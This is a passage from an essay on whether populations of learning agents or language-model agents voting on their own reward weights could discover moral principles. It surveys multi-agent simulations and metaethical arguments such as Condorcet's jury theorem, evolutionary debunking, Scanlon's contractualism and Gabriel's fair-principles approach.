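Other researchers have let agents change their own rewards without a vote. In *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, Tilbury and Radke (2025) used a game called Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river. Six agents belonged to three teams of two. Each agent had three weights, adding up to 1, that set how much of its reward it kept, shared with its teammate and shared with everybody. One part of the agent learned to play, while another adjusted the weights every 96 games to increase the reward the agent ended up with.

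An agent's claim on a shared pool depended on the weight it gave that pool. Suppose two agents earn 10 and 2. If both share everything, each ends up with 6. If the richer one shares only half, it ends up with 7.33 and the poorer one with 4.67. The total is 12 both times, so agents can't create reward by choosing weights that make them easier to please. Total contentment could win a vote if reward changes were unrestricted, but this rule prevents it.

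The agents began by sharing everything and ended up earning 34.2 per cent more than a population that kept sharing everything. They also settled on different weights from one another, perhaps because the game needs both cleaners and apple pickers. When Tilbury and Radke gave these weights to new agents and kept them fixed, the new population earned slightly more than any other they had tested, and its earnings were spread much more equally than those of the previous best. A population may therefore do well without agreeing on one list of weights. But the new agents played the same game, and the designers had fixed the teams and the sharing formula.

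*Moral Enhancement* models a population whose members can take drugs that change how much they care about themselves and others. In each of 5,000 rounds, 100 agents each play ten two-person games against random partners. They then move the weights they give themselves and others partway towards those of an agent that seems to be doing well, and occasionally change them at random. The model tracks what agents gain separately from how satisfied they are by their own standards.

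Agents playing randomly generated games end up either prosocial, wanting good outcomes for themselves and others, or sadomasochistic, wanting bad outcomes for both. Suppose a prosocial agent gives its own gain and its partner's a weight of 0.5 each, and a sadomasochist gives each a weight of −0.5. Two prosocial agents who both gain 4 each have a satisfaction of 4, and so do two sadomasochists who both lose 4. Either kind of agent can satisfy itself and a partner of the same kind at the same time, so neither has a reason to change. A population of sadomasochists would presumably vote unanimously to keep its weights.

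The sadomasochistic state nearly always breaks down if the designers remove the 5 per cent of agents who gain least and replace them with typical humans or copies of other agents. If they remove only about 1 per cent, the population remains an unstable mixture of prosocial and sadistic agents. *Moral Enhancement* suggests that the realistic removal rate for developed countries is below 5 per cent and quite possibly below 1 per cent. The encouraging result at 5 per cent therefore depends on a harsher rule of survival than most rich societies have, and the agents did not choose that rule.

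The paper also considers one agent that reasons about which weights to adopt while everyone else stays the same. Among typical humans, a selfish agent gains by becoming more prosocial, because it then reaches better outcomes with its partners. Against random agents in random games, a selfish agent that reasons this way becomes an altruist, and then has reason to become selfish again. A prosocial agent has no reason to change in either case. This is a good argument for the stability of prosocial values, but the model assumes that agents know each other's preferences, which helps a kind agent find partners who will treat it well.

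### Choosing, copying and voting

The shared well example shows that how a population reaches a norm can matter more than what its members want. Suppose all the farmers care only about their own harvest, which is again 0.5 each if everyone draws lightly and 0.4 if everyone draws heavily. A single heavy drawer among light drawers harvests 0.7, and a single light drawer among heavy drawers harvests 0.3. The farmers can adopt new weights that would make them draw lightly.

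| How weights change | Comparison that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each farmer chooses alone | 0.7 against 0.5, or 0.4 against 0.3 | heavy draws |
| Farmers copy the neighbour with the largest harvest | 0.7 against 0.5 | heavy draws |
| Villages that run out of water disappear | 0.5 against 0.4 | light draws |
| Everyone votes on a change that binds the whole village | 0.5 against 0.4 | light draws |

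The vote passes unanimously because nobody has to change before the others do, which is an advantage of voting over individual choice. *Moral Enhancement* also found that when agents each try to increase their own satisfaction, they can make everybody less satisfied, so letting people choose what satisfies them doesn't remove the problem. The farmers could escape it without a vote if they could see each other's weights and agree to draw lightly only with others who did the same.

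But individual choice has the advantage that nobody changes anyone else's values. If agents who are free to differ all choose the same weights, their agreement is more impressive than a 2-to-1 vote that forces the third agent to comply. Selection by success requires no consent. It shows which values survive under a given test of success, and in the well example the result can reverse when the test measures the success of whole villages instead of single farmers.

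### Populations with built-in morals

Many simulations study how agents with fixed values behave, not how values are chosen. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, put 16 agents into a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Agents chose their partners after seeing everyone's last move. There were nine types of agent: one selfish, four prosocial and four antisocial. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the other eight types.

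Two of the prosocial types show how much the exact definition of a value matters. A utilitarian agent's reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, and an equality agent's reward is 1 minus the ratio of the gap between the payoffs to their sum.

| Moves | Payoffs | Utilitarian reward | Equality reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 | 1 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 0 and 4 | 4 | 0 |
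| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |

Populations with a utilitarian majority reached about 70 per cent cooperation. Equality agents never learned to cooperate fully, because mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation. A population that voted to value only equality could therefore end up equally poor, although hardly anyone would have voted for that outcome.

Agents with the same weights also behaved differently depending on who else was in the population. Selfish agents mostly defected, but they learned to cooperate nearly 40 per cent of the time with an equality majority, compared with about 10 per cent late in training with a utilitarian majority. In another population, eight agents received a penalty for defecting against anyone who had just cooperated. They almost always cooperated, but kept choosing aggressive partners who exploited them, so overall cooperation was only about 60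 per cent. To judge a reward change, voters therefore need to know how the rest of the population will respond as well as what the weights are. Tennant and colleagues could find out that response only by running the simulation.

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) builds Rawls's concern for the worst-off into agents' rewards. Four agents looked for berries, which they could eat or throw to one another. An agent gained 0.4 in reward when it improved the position of the worst-off agent and lost 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't. The researchers cut the rewards for finding and eating berries so that the fairness bonus wouldn't give these agents an easy advantage over a comparison group. Both groups also earned 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent.

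Agents with the fairness rule threw berries more often, especially when they were healthy and a neighbour was doing badly. In a version where each agent had its own plot of land, the worst-off agent's well-being, measured roughly in days left to live, rose from 7.18 to 10.82. The Gini index of well-being fell from 0.20 to 0.10, and total well-being rose from 51.5 to 59.8. Because helping the worst-off did not reduce the total, the experiment provides little evidence about cases where Rawls and Harsanyi disagree.

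Woodgate and colleagues counted a behaviour as a norm once 90 per cent of agents had adopted it. The agents learned for themselves when to throw berries, but the researchers built in the principle that the worst-off should come first, because agents who merely learn from what a society does may copy its injustices. The agents followed the principle, as the researchers intended. A designer who preferred Harsanyi's view could have rewarded agents for raising the average instead, and 90 per cent might well have adopted norms that raised it.

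### Language models as voters and hunter-gatherers

Agents built from language models can propose rules and argue about them, which simple learners can't. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, had such agents manage a shared lake over six rounds. In the smaller groups with elections, four neutral voters chose by plurality between the policies of four candidates, whose assigned characters ranged from altruistic to competitive. Every agent then decided privately how much to harvest. Across three language models, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 per cent more in total than groups without leaders, and lasted 128.6 per cent longer.

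Voters usually preferred candidates who cared about the group, and competitive candidates often received no votes. But elections did not produce the best results in every setting. With eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, the average total harvest was 179 under elected leaders, 221 under a permanent prosocial leader and 101 under a permanent competitive one. Equality, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 with elections and 0.97 under the prosocial leader. The elections mainly protected groups from being stuck with a bad leader. Faulkner and colleagues had assigned the candidates their values, and voting did not change anyone's values.

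The agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) had more power, because they wrote laws as short computer programs and voted on them, and the laws that passed took effect automatically in later rounds. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. When there were too few fish for everyone, it gave no advantage. Agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, and then voted them down. These votes were a failure by the standard of group survival, but someone who believes in individual rights might think the agents were right to reject the laws, and the simulation can't show which view is correct.

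Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, studied selection, much as Hutchins had proposed. Their simulated hunter-gatherers could hunt, share food, rob, fight and have children. Each run began with two agents of each of four moral types, and children always inherited their parents' type. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps. Several types could survive in the same run.

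| Setting | Runs | Help everyone | Help those who help back | Help only family | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that the two types who help beyond their families are the most stable. The totals mostly support this: agents who help everyone survived in 12 of the 20 runs, and selfish agents in only 4. One reason was that selfish agents saw each other as rivals and attacked first. But no type did best in every setting, so a vote decided by survival would have no consistent winner. With plentiful food, agents who help those who help back survived no more often than selfish ones. Most of the other differences amount to one or two runs.

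These simulations are weak evidence that different minds would discover the same principles independently, because language models learn from human writing, including fables, scriptures, philosophy and arguments about overfishing. When they choose a generous leader, they may be repeating a common lesson from that writing. Zhou and colleagues ran the plentiful setting on three models from different companies, and family-focused agents survived most often with all of them. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one model, but the three had probably learned from much of the same writing.

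Agents in one population also often run on the same model. The voters in Faulkner and colleagues' study did, and the model always output its most likely answer. Four votes from such agents are more like one voter answering with four different sets of memories than four independent opinions.

Agents' instructions can also supply their values. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents propose amendments to their society's constitution, but they are told to consider whether the rules could "better balance survival and productivity". In *NomicLaw* (2025), agents propose laws and may vote for their own. A winning proposal earns 10 points, so agents may be voting only to win. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) comes closer to a vote on values. Villagers by a lake each have a personal strategy, which they consider when voting on a new shared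 policy for the village. But they vote on how to fish, not on what they find rewarding.

### The missing experiment

A proper test would combine parts that these studies tried separately. It should start with simple learning agents that have never been trained on human writing and whose rewards combine the three features from the river example. In each scenario, the agents would live for a while under the present weights and under several proposed changes, then rank these options by their original weights. The experimenters should also record how agents rank the options after each change, to catch changes that are popular only because they make voters easier to please.

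| What to vary | How | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | three ways of drawing them, including tight clusters and some negative weights | a result that depends on the first population |
| Roles | chance reassigns them, or the same agents stay strong | a principle that only vulnerable agents support |
| Voting rule | majority votes in random order, 64 per cent rule, Borda count, instant runoff | a winner that the rule created |
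| Electorate | no copies, or one agent copied until it has a third of the votes | a result that an owner could buy |

Each ballot needs at least three options, or agreement between the rules would mean little.

The experimenters should look for winning changes in one set of scenarios and test them in a second, held-back set. Otherwise they will mistake lucky winners for principles. If they try 1,000 changes that each have a one-in-three chance of winning any given vote, about 37 will win in three scenarios out of three, but almost certainly none will win in 20 out of 20. Lucky streaks would be more common in practice because the same agents would vote in similar ways each time, so the held-back scenarios must differ enough to change some votes. With ten populations for each way of drawing the weights, 20 held-back scenarios, four voting rules and two electorates, the test needs 4,800 votes,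 which is manageable for simple agents.

The experimenters also have to say in advance what would count as failure. A reasonable standard is that the search has failed if no change wins in all 20 held-back scenarios, under all four rules and with both electorates, in at least nine tenths of the starting populations. If a change passes only when the populations contain no negative weights, they should report that as a conditional result rather than redefine the range afterwards. They could also make the more specific prediction that a lasting ban on taking from others will pass when chance reassigns the roles and fail when the same agents stay strong. If the ban failed even with changing roles, that would cast doubt on the best argument for the whole procedure.

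Researchers could then run the same scenarios with agents built from language models. If those agents agreed on a principle that the simple learners kept rejecting, they would most likely have learned it from humans.

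## What agreement would show about morality

Suppose someone runs that experiment and a change that gives more weight to harm avoidance wins in all 20 held-back scenarios, under every voting rule and with both electorates. Whether the population has then learned anything about morality depends on what makes a moral principle correct, and philosophers have at least four answers.

Moral realists hold that some moral truths don't depend on anybody's attitudes. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) gives the example that Hitler was morally depraved, which realists take to be true whatever anyone thinks, now or after any amount of reflection. For a realist, a vote can be evidence of a moral truth, as readings from several thermometers are evidence of the temperature. Constructivists think a principle is correct because the right procedure, such as a person's careful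 reflection on their own values, would produce it. For contractualists, that procedure is a search for principles that people could justify to one another. Subjectivists think moral judgements depend on what the people making them care about, so for them the vote is a poll of what these voters care about.

Past agreement about slavery is a hard test for all four. People kept slaves in ancient Mesopotamia, Greece, Rome and China, and later in much of Africa, the Islamic world and the Americas. For most of that time, few people with any power thought slavery should end. Their acceptance of it lasted through changes of climate, religion, economy and government, much as a scenario-invariant principle would. Those in power rarely asked the enslaved, but giving slaves a vote would not have guaranteed abolition. If 60 people in 100 were free, 40 were enslaved, and everyone voted for their own gain,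 they would have kept slavery by 60 to 40 in every scenario.

### When a majority is likely to be right

The best argument for treating a vote as evidence comes from Condorcet, who published a theorem about juries in 1785 alongside his work on cycles. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same chance $p$ of choosing the correct one, and the votes are independent. With three voters and $p = 0.55$, all three are right 16.6 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 40.8 per cent of the time, so the majority is right about 57 per cent of the time. For 101 voters, the chance is

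$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k} p^k (1-p)^{101-k}$$

which is about 84 per cent when $p = 0.55$. With 1,001 voters, it exceeds 99.9 per cent. Voters who are barely better than a coin can therefore be almost infallible together.

The theorem also implies that a majority is less reliable than a single voter when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the 101 voters is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. A realist who wants to learn from a vote must therefore know whether the voters are above or below 50 per cent, and free Romans were probably below it on slavery.

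Researchers can check the past answers of juries or weather forecasters against what happened, but nobody has a comparable way to check moral answers. An examiner could test voters on moral questions that now seem settled, but this would only measure their agreement with the examiner's own time. An examiner in a slave society, for example, would have failed the abolitionists. The philosopher David Estlund uses a similar point to defend democracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), he accepts that some citizens judge better than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. That is a good reason to let everyone vote, but it gives no assurance that the majority is right.

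Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum raise two more difficulties in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025). The theorem also applies to a panel of moral experts, which would do better than the public if its members were better judges. The theorem also assumes that there is a moral fact to find, yet many people want a vote because they doubt that one exists or that anyone could know it. A constructivist can still use the theorem if the correct answer exists before the vote, for instance as what people would endorse after reflection. But if the vote itself makes a principle correct, the voters have nothing to be right or wrong about beforehand, so the theorem does not apply.

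### Errors that voters share

Independence is even harder to come by than competence. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they may still have read the same books, learned the same concepts and heard the same misleading evidence. If one of them is wrong, the others are then more likely to be wrong too. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula for the number of independent votes that $N$ correlated votes are worth:

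$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two votes. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 101 voters are worth about nine. At 55 per cent each, nine independent voters would produce a correct majority only 62 per cent of the time. Adding voters hardly helps, because at this correlation even a million are worth no more than ten.

Language models can make many of the same mistakes on questions that have an answer key. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting didn't reliably pick out the correct answer. Using better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors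 in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A population of such agents might also agree about morality because they share the same errors.

The influences voters share limit how reliable a majority vote can be, even in a very large electorate. Suppose a culture helps people with 70 per cent of moral questions, so that each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, and misleads them about the other 30 per cent, where each is right only 40 per cent of the time. The average voter is then right 54 per cent of the time overall. If voters' errors were independent, the majority in a huge electorate would almost always be right. But because these voters share a culture, the majority will get nearly all of the 70 per cent right and nearly all of the 30 per cent wrong, so its reliability approaches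 70 per cent as the electorate grows.

Repeating the vote in 20 scenarios doesn't remove this limit. If the culture misleads its members about slavery, they will probably get it wrong in the desert, on the ship and in the hospital. An observer who counted the results as 20 separate successes would become more confident without having learned much. Agreement among voters from cultures that developed separately would be better evidence, but their judgments still wouldn't be fully independent, because all humans share ancestry.

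### What evolution does to the evidence

Someone who discovers that a pill made them believe baobab trees are native to Australia has lost their reason for believing it, although the belief might still be true. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt this example from the philosopher Richard Joyce to explain evolutionary debunking arguments. In these arguments, natural selection causes our moral beliefs the way the pill caused the belief about baobabs.

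Street's version, the best known, is directed against realism. Natural selection strongly favoured creatures that valued their own survival, cared for their young and returned favours. Creatures that treated danger as a reason to approach it left few descendants. If humans had evolved like lions, males might feel they ought to kill other males' offspring, and females might not hold it against them. If humans had evolved like social insects, they might value their own lives only for their use to the community. In either case, their considered moral views would presumably differ from ours too.

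A moral realist has to explain how the evolutionary pressures that shaped our values relate to moral truth. If they are unrelated, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. Street argues that reflection can't fix this, because people can test a value only against their other values, which evolution also shaped.

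Realists can reply that evolution favoured people who saw the moral truth because this helped them survive, as speed helped cheetahs. Street thinks this is poor science. Parents who care for their children have more surviving children whether or not it is true that they ought to care for them, so moral truth adds nothing to the explanation.

If Street is right, the agreement that Curry and colleagues found among 60 societies is weak evidence of moral truth. We would expect evolution to produce most of the seven rules, such as helping family and returning favours, whether or not they are true. Suppose an observer thinks a principle is as likely to be true as false. If humans would agree on it 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 90 per cent of the time if it were false, their agreement raises the observer's confidence only from 50 to 51 per cent.

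Realists have several replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that evolution tracked moral facts all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers what follows if a moral claim is true and what follows if it is false. If pleasure is good, for example, then creatures that evolved to think so are right, even though they didn't evolve to think so because it was true. If pleasure isn't good, we are badly mistaken, but realists already knew that was possible. Skarsaune concludes that Darwin gives realists no new reason to worry. The argument shows that a realist's beliefs can be consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who wants a reason to trust those beliefs that doesn't assume one of them.

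The Harvard course notes *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) discuss another common reply, that the argument proves too much. Evolution also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something. If that influence makes realism about moral reasons untenable, it should also make realism about reasons for belief untenable, and few people want to say that what the evidence supports depends on their attitudes. Street's supporters must either accept that conclusion or explain why moral reasons are different.

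Narrower debunking arguments may matter more to someone organising a vote. Dale and Saad describe several that target particular values, such as selfishness, the desire for retribution or the habit of ranking humans above other animals. They suggest these arguments could affect whose preferences an AI should count. If humans look down on digital minds only because their ancestors had no chance to cooperate with any, that attitude is a bad reason to deny those minds a vote. But an organiser who applied this test selectively could get almost any result, because evolution can explain why B cares about equality and, if A is human, why A cares so much about its own gain.

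Dale and Saad also worry that an AI could abandon good values after hearing a debunking argument. They propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that can act only with a high level of agreement, which designers could set at a majority or at full consensus. In their suggested test, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in moral rules and a defender of common sense. The copies read invented evidence that evolution alone explains why people think early death is bad, then vote on whether to kill a fictional person in return for a slightly larger budget. The test requires consensus, so one vote against would stop the killing. Requiring consensus is sensible wherever doing nothing is safe, but three copies of one model may well accept the same bad argument.

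### Whether rational agents would converge

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that what a person has reason to do is what a fully rational version of that person would want them to do. This ideal version knows all the relevant facts and has coherent desires. Smith thought that when people talk about moral reasons, they assume that all fully rational agents would want the same things in the same circumstances. If they wouldn't, there are no moral facts of the kind people have in mind. He took some encouragement from history, because argument had helped to end disagreements over slavery, workers' rights and democracy that had seemed hopeless.

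On this view, the old consensus on slavery doesn't count against convergence, because the slaveholders were not fully rational. They believed falsehoods about the people they enslaved, and many applied principles to themselves that they refused to apply to their slaves. But today's voters aren't fully rational either, which weakens the evidence from any actual vote. A principle's winning in every scenario would support Smith's view only if the voters had moved closer together as they learned more and reasoned better. Agreement produced by a reward change that overwrites everybody's weights isn't evidence of what they would have concluded by reasoning.

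Street expects no such convergence. In Street's constructivist alternative to realism, a person has a reason to do something if they would still judge that they do after reconciling all their judgements. People who start with different values may therefore end up with different reasons. In later papers, Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who cared only about making others suffer would be making no mistake. Most real slaveholders had other values, which might have turned them against slavery if they had known the facts. But a perfectly consistent slaveholder might have had no reason to stop, even though other people would have had strong reasons to intervene.

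Dale and Saad point out that constructivism only partly escapes the debunking argument. If moral facts depend on people's own attitudes, it seems that evolution can't have led people away from them. Yet if someone believes that wasting food is always wrong but would drop the belief on learning how it evolved, the belief is mistaken by that person's own standard. A constructivist should therefore want voters to know where their values came from before they vote.

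In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai sets out a wider range of possibilities.

| If this is the case | Then agents who reflect |
|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings come to follow them | mostly end up with similar values |
| There are such facts, but they move only part of each mind | share moral values and keep some of their own |
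| There are only facts about how to turn feelings and drives into consistent preferences | each have a correct result, which may differ from other agents' |
| There are no such facts, but each person's reflection settles down | each reach their own result |
| Reflection doesn't settle, and may depend on whether someone had coffee first | may end up with different values on another day |
| There are no facts even about what is rational | have no agreed standard of success |

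The top two rows predict wide agreement, but an all-human electorate might agree under the next two as well, because human minds are similar. Telling these possibilities apart would require an electorate with very different minds. Even then, agreement could have more than one explanation. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that an AI might come to share human values either by discovering objective moral truths or by adopting values that had evolved in humans. The simple learners in the proposed experiment have no human ancestors and have read no human books, but they face the same problems of cooperation that our ancestors faced. If they vote for a ban on taking because it increases their reward, they have reached the same solution that evolution produced in humans, and a realist still has to show that the principle behind it is true.

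Dai also distinguishes what agents should value from what they would accept as a compromise. When the weak agents paid the strong to stop robbing them, the agreement was unanimous, but nobody had to change their mind about right and wrong.

### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Applying this test doesn't require predicting which principles everyone would eventually accept. Most people, or even everyone, could vote for a principle that someone could still reasonably reject.

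In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. If they voted for their own enjoyment, Jones would lose. Scanlon compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, rather than adding the viewers' complaints together. No single viewer's complaint about missing part of a match comes close to Jones's complaint about being left in agony.

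The same method gives a new result for the 60 strong agents and 40 weak ones. Suppose that when taking is allowed, each strong agent gains 2 and each weak agent loses 2.5. The strong vote to allow it, 60 to 40, and average welfare rises by 0.2, so Harsanyi's impartial observer would allow it too. But each weak agent's complaint against allowing it is larger than any strong agent's complaint against a ban. If nothing else is relevant, the weak can reasonably reject a rule that allows taking, and the strong can't reasonably reject a ban.

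Slavery easily fails this test because a slave can reasonably reject it, however many people benefit and however many scenarios they win. This would be true even if the slaves had come to accept their position and voted for it themselves, as the adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* suggest some might. A slaveholder's vote against abolition doesn't show that anyone can reasonably reject abolition. Unanimity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a principle to pass the test.

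Critics object that refusing to add up complaints can be just as troubling. If only the size of each agent's loss mattered, one agent who would lose 2.5 could block a change that would give 2 to each of a million others. Scanlon also considers other things, such as whether a principle is arbitrary or unfair, but this makes the test harder to apply. Someone has to judge which objections are reasonable, and that is already a moral judgement. A vote can't settle which objections are reasonable, but it can help to find them. If A votes no and explains why, a contractualist will learn more from the explanation than from the 2 to 1 result.

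### Aiming for fair principles instead of true ones

Perhaps a population doesn't need to know which of these views is right. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task in choosing values for AI is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. He doubts that any existing moral theory is the whole truth. Even if one were, its supporters couldn't expect evidence and argument to convince everyone, since reasonable people disagree about how to live. Building it into a powerful technology would then impose it on people who reject it.

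Gabriel considers three ways of finding fair principles: Rawls's veil of ignorance, combining people's views by voting or another method from social choice, and what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Human rights are Gabriel's main example of such a consensus. Some people support them because they believe life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have a good record of reducing harm. Rights against violence have wide support but don't give an AI a goal to aim for. Rights to food, housing or health care offer more guidance but have less support.

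People can also agree on words while disagreeing about what they require. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what these principles meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. Private companies produced the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation.

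Gabriel's later paper with Geoffrey Keeling, *A Matter of Principle?*, puts more emphasis on the process. Gabriel and Keeling criticise the common proposals that an AI should follow its user's intentions or be helpful, honest and harmless, for giving too little guidance when several people have a stake in what the AI does and for not showing why those people should accept it. They would instead align AI with principles that come out of fair processes and that its makers can justify to everyone affected. This is closer to Scanlon than to majority rule, because a majority's approval doesn't by itself justify anything to the people it outvoted. Steingrüber and Baum describe democratic approaches as attempts to find a political justification where a theoretical one is missing. They warn that giving people a say may not be enough to make coercion legitimate, and suggest combining public participation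 with expert judgement and safeguards against anyone monopolising AI.

A vote on reward changes meets some of Gabriel's criteria for a process. He wants detailed guidance with few gaps, and a list of weights can be used to rank any two outcomes that someone can score, which is more than most statements of principle allow. Voters also have to say how much fairness should count, which makes it harder to hide a disagreement by agreeing only on the word.

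But the vote conflicts with Gabriel's proposal in two ways. First, an overlapping consensus lets people keep their own values and agree only on rules for a shared purpose, whereas a reward change replaces those values. B and C can accept the same limit on water use for different reasons, but if both receive the weights (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), they no longer have different reasons. Second, Gabriel wants principles that people continue to endorse after seeing them in practice. That check is useful when people's values stay the same, but a reward change can make people endorse it, as total contentment does.

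The population could avoid both problems by voting on the weights of a shared AI, such as the program that allocates the river's water, rather than on its members' own weights. Members could then judge the results by values the vote had not changed, and reverse the decision if it was a mistake. The losers would still need a reason to accept the result. A, for example, might accept a limit on its water if it could see that the limit was fair to the people downstream, but not merely because the limit had won by 2 to 1.

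Gabriel adds that a good process must allow for widespread moral error, since past societies accepted serious injustices and ours may be doing the same. This is hard. In a vote among the free citizens of a slave society, people of different religions and philosophies could have supported slavery for different reasons, and so reached an overlapping consensus. Gabriel's approach rules out such a consensus because it starts from the conviction that people are free and equal. But the citizens would have had to accept that this applied to their slaves before they voted, and then they would hardly have needed a vote to condemn slavery.
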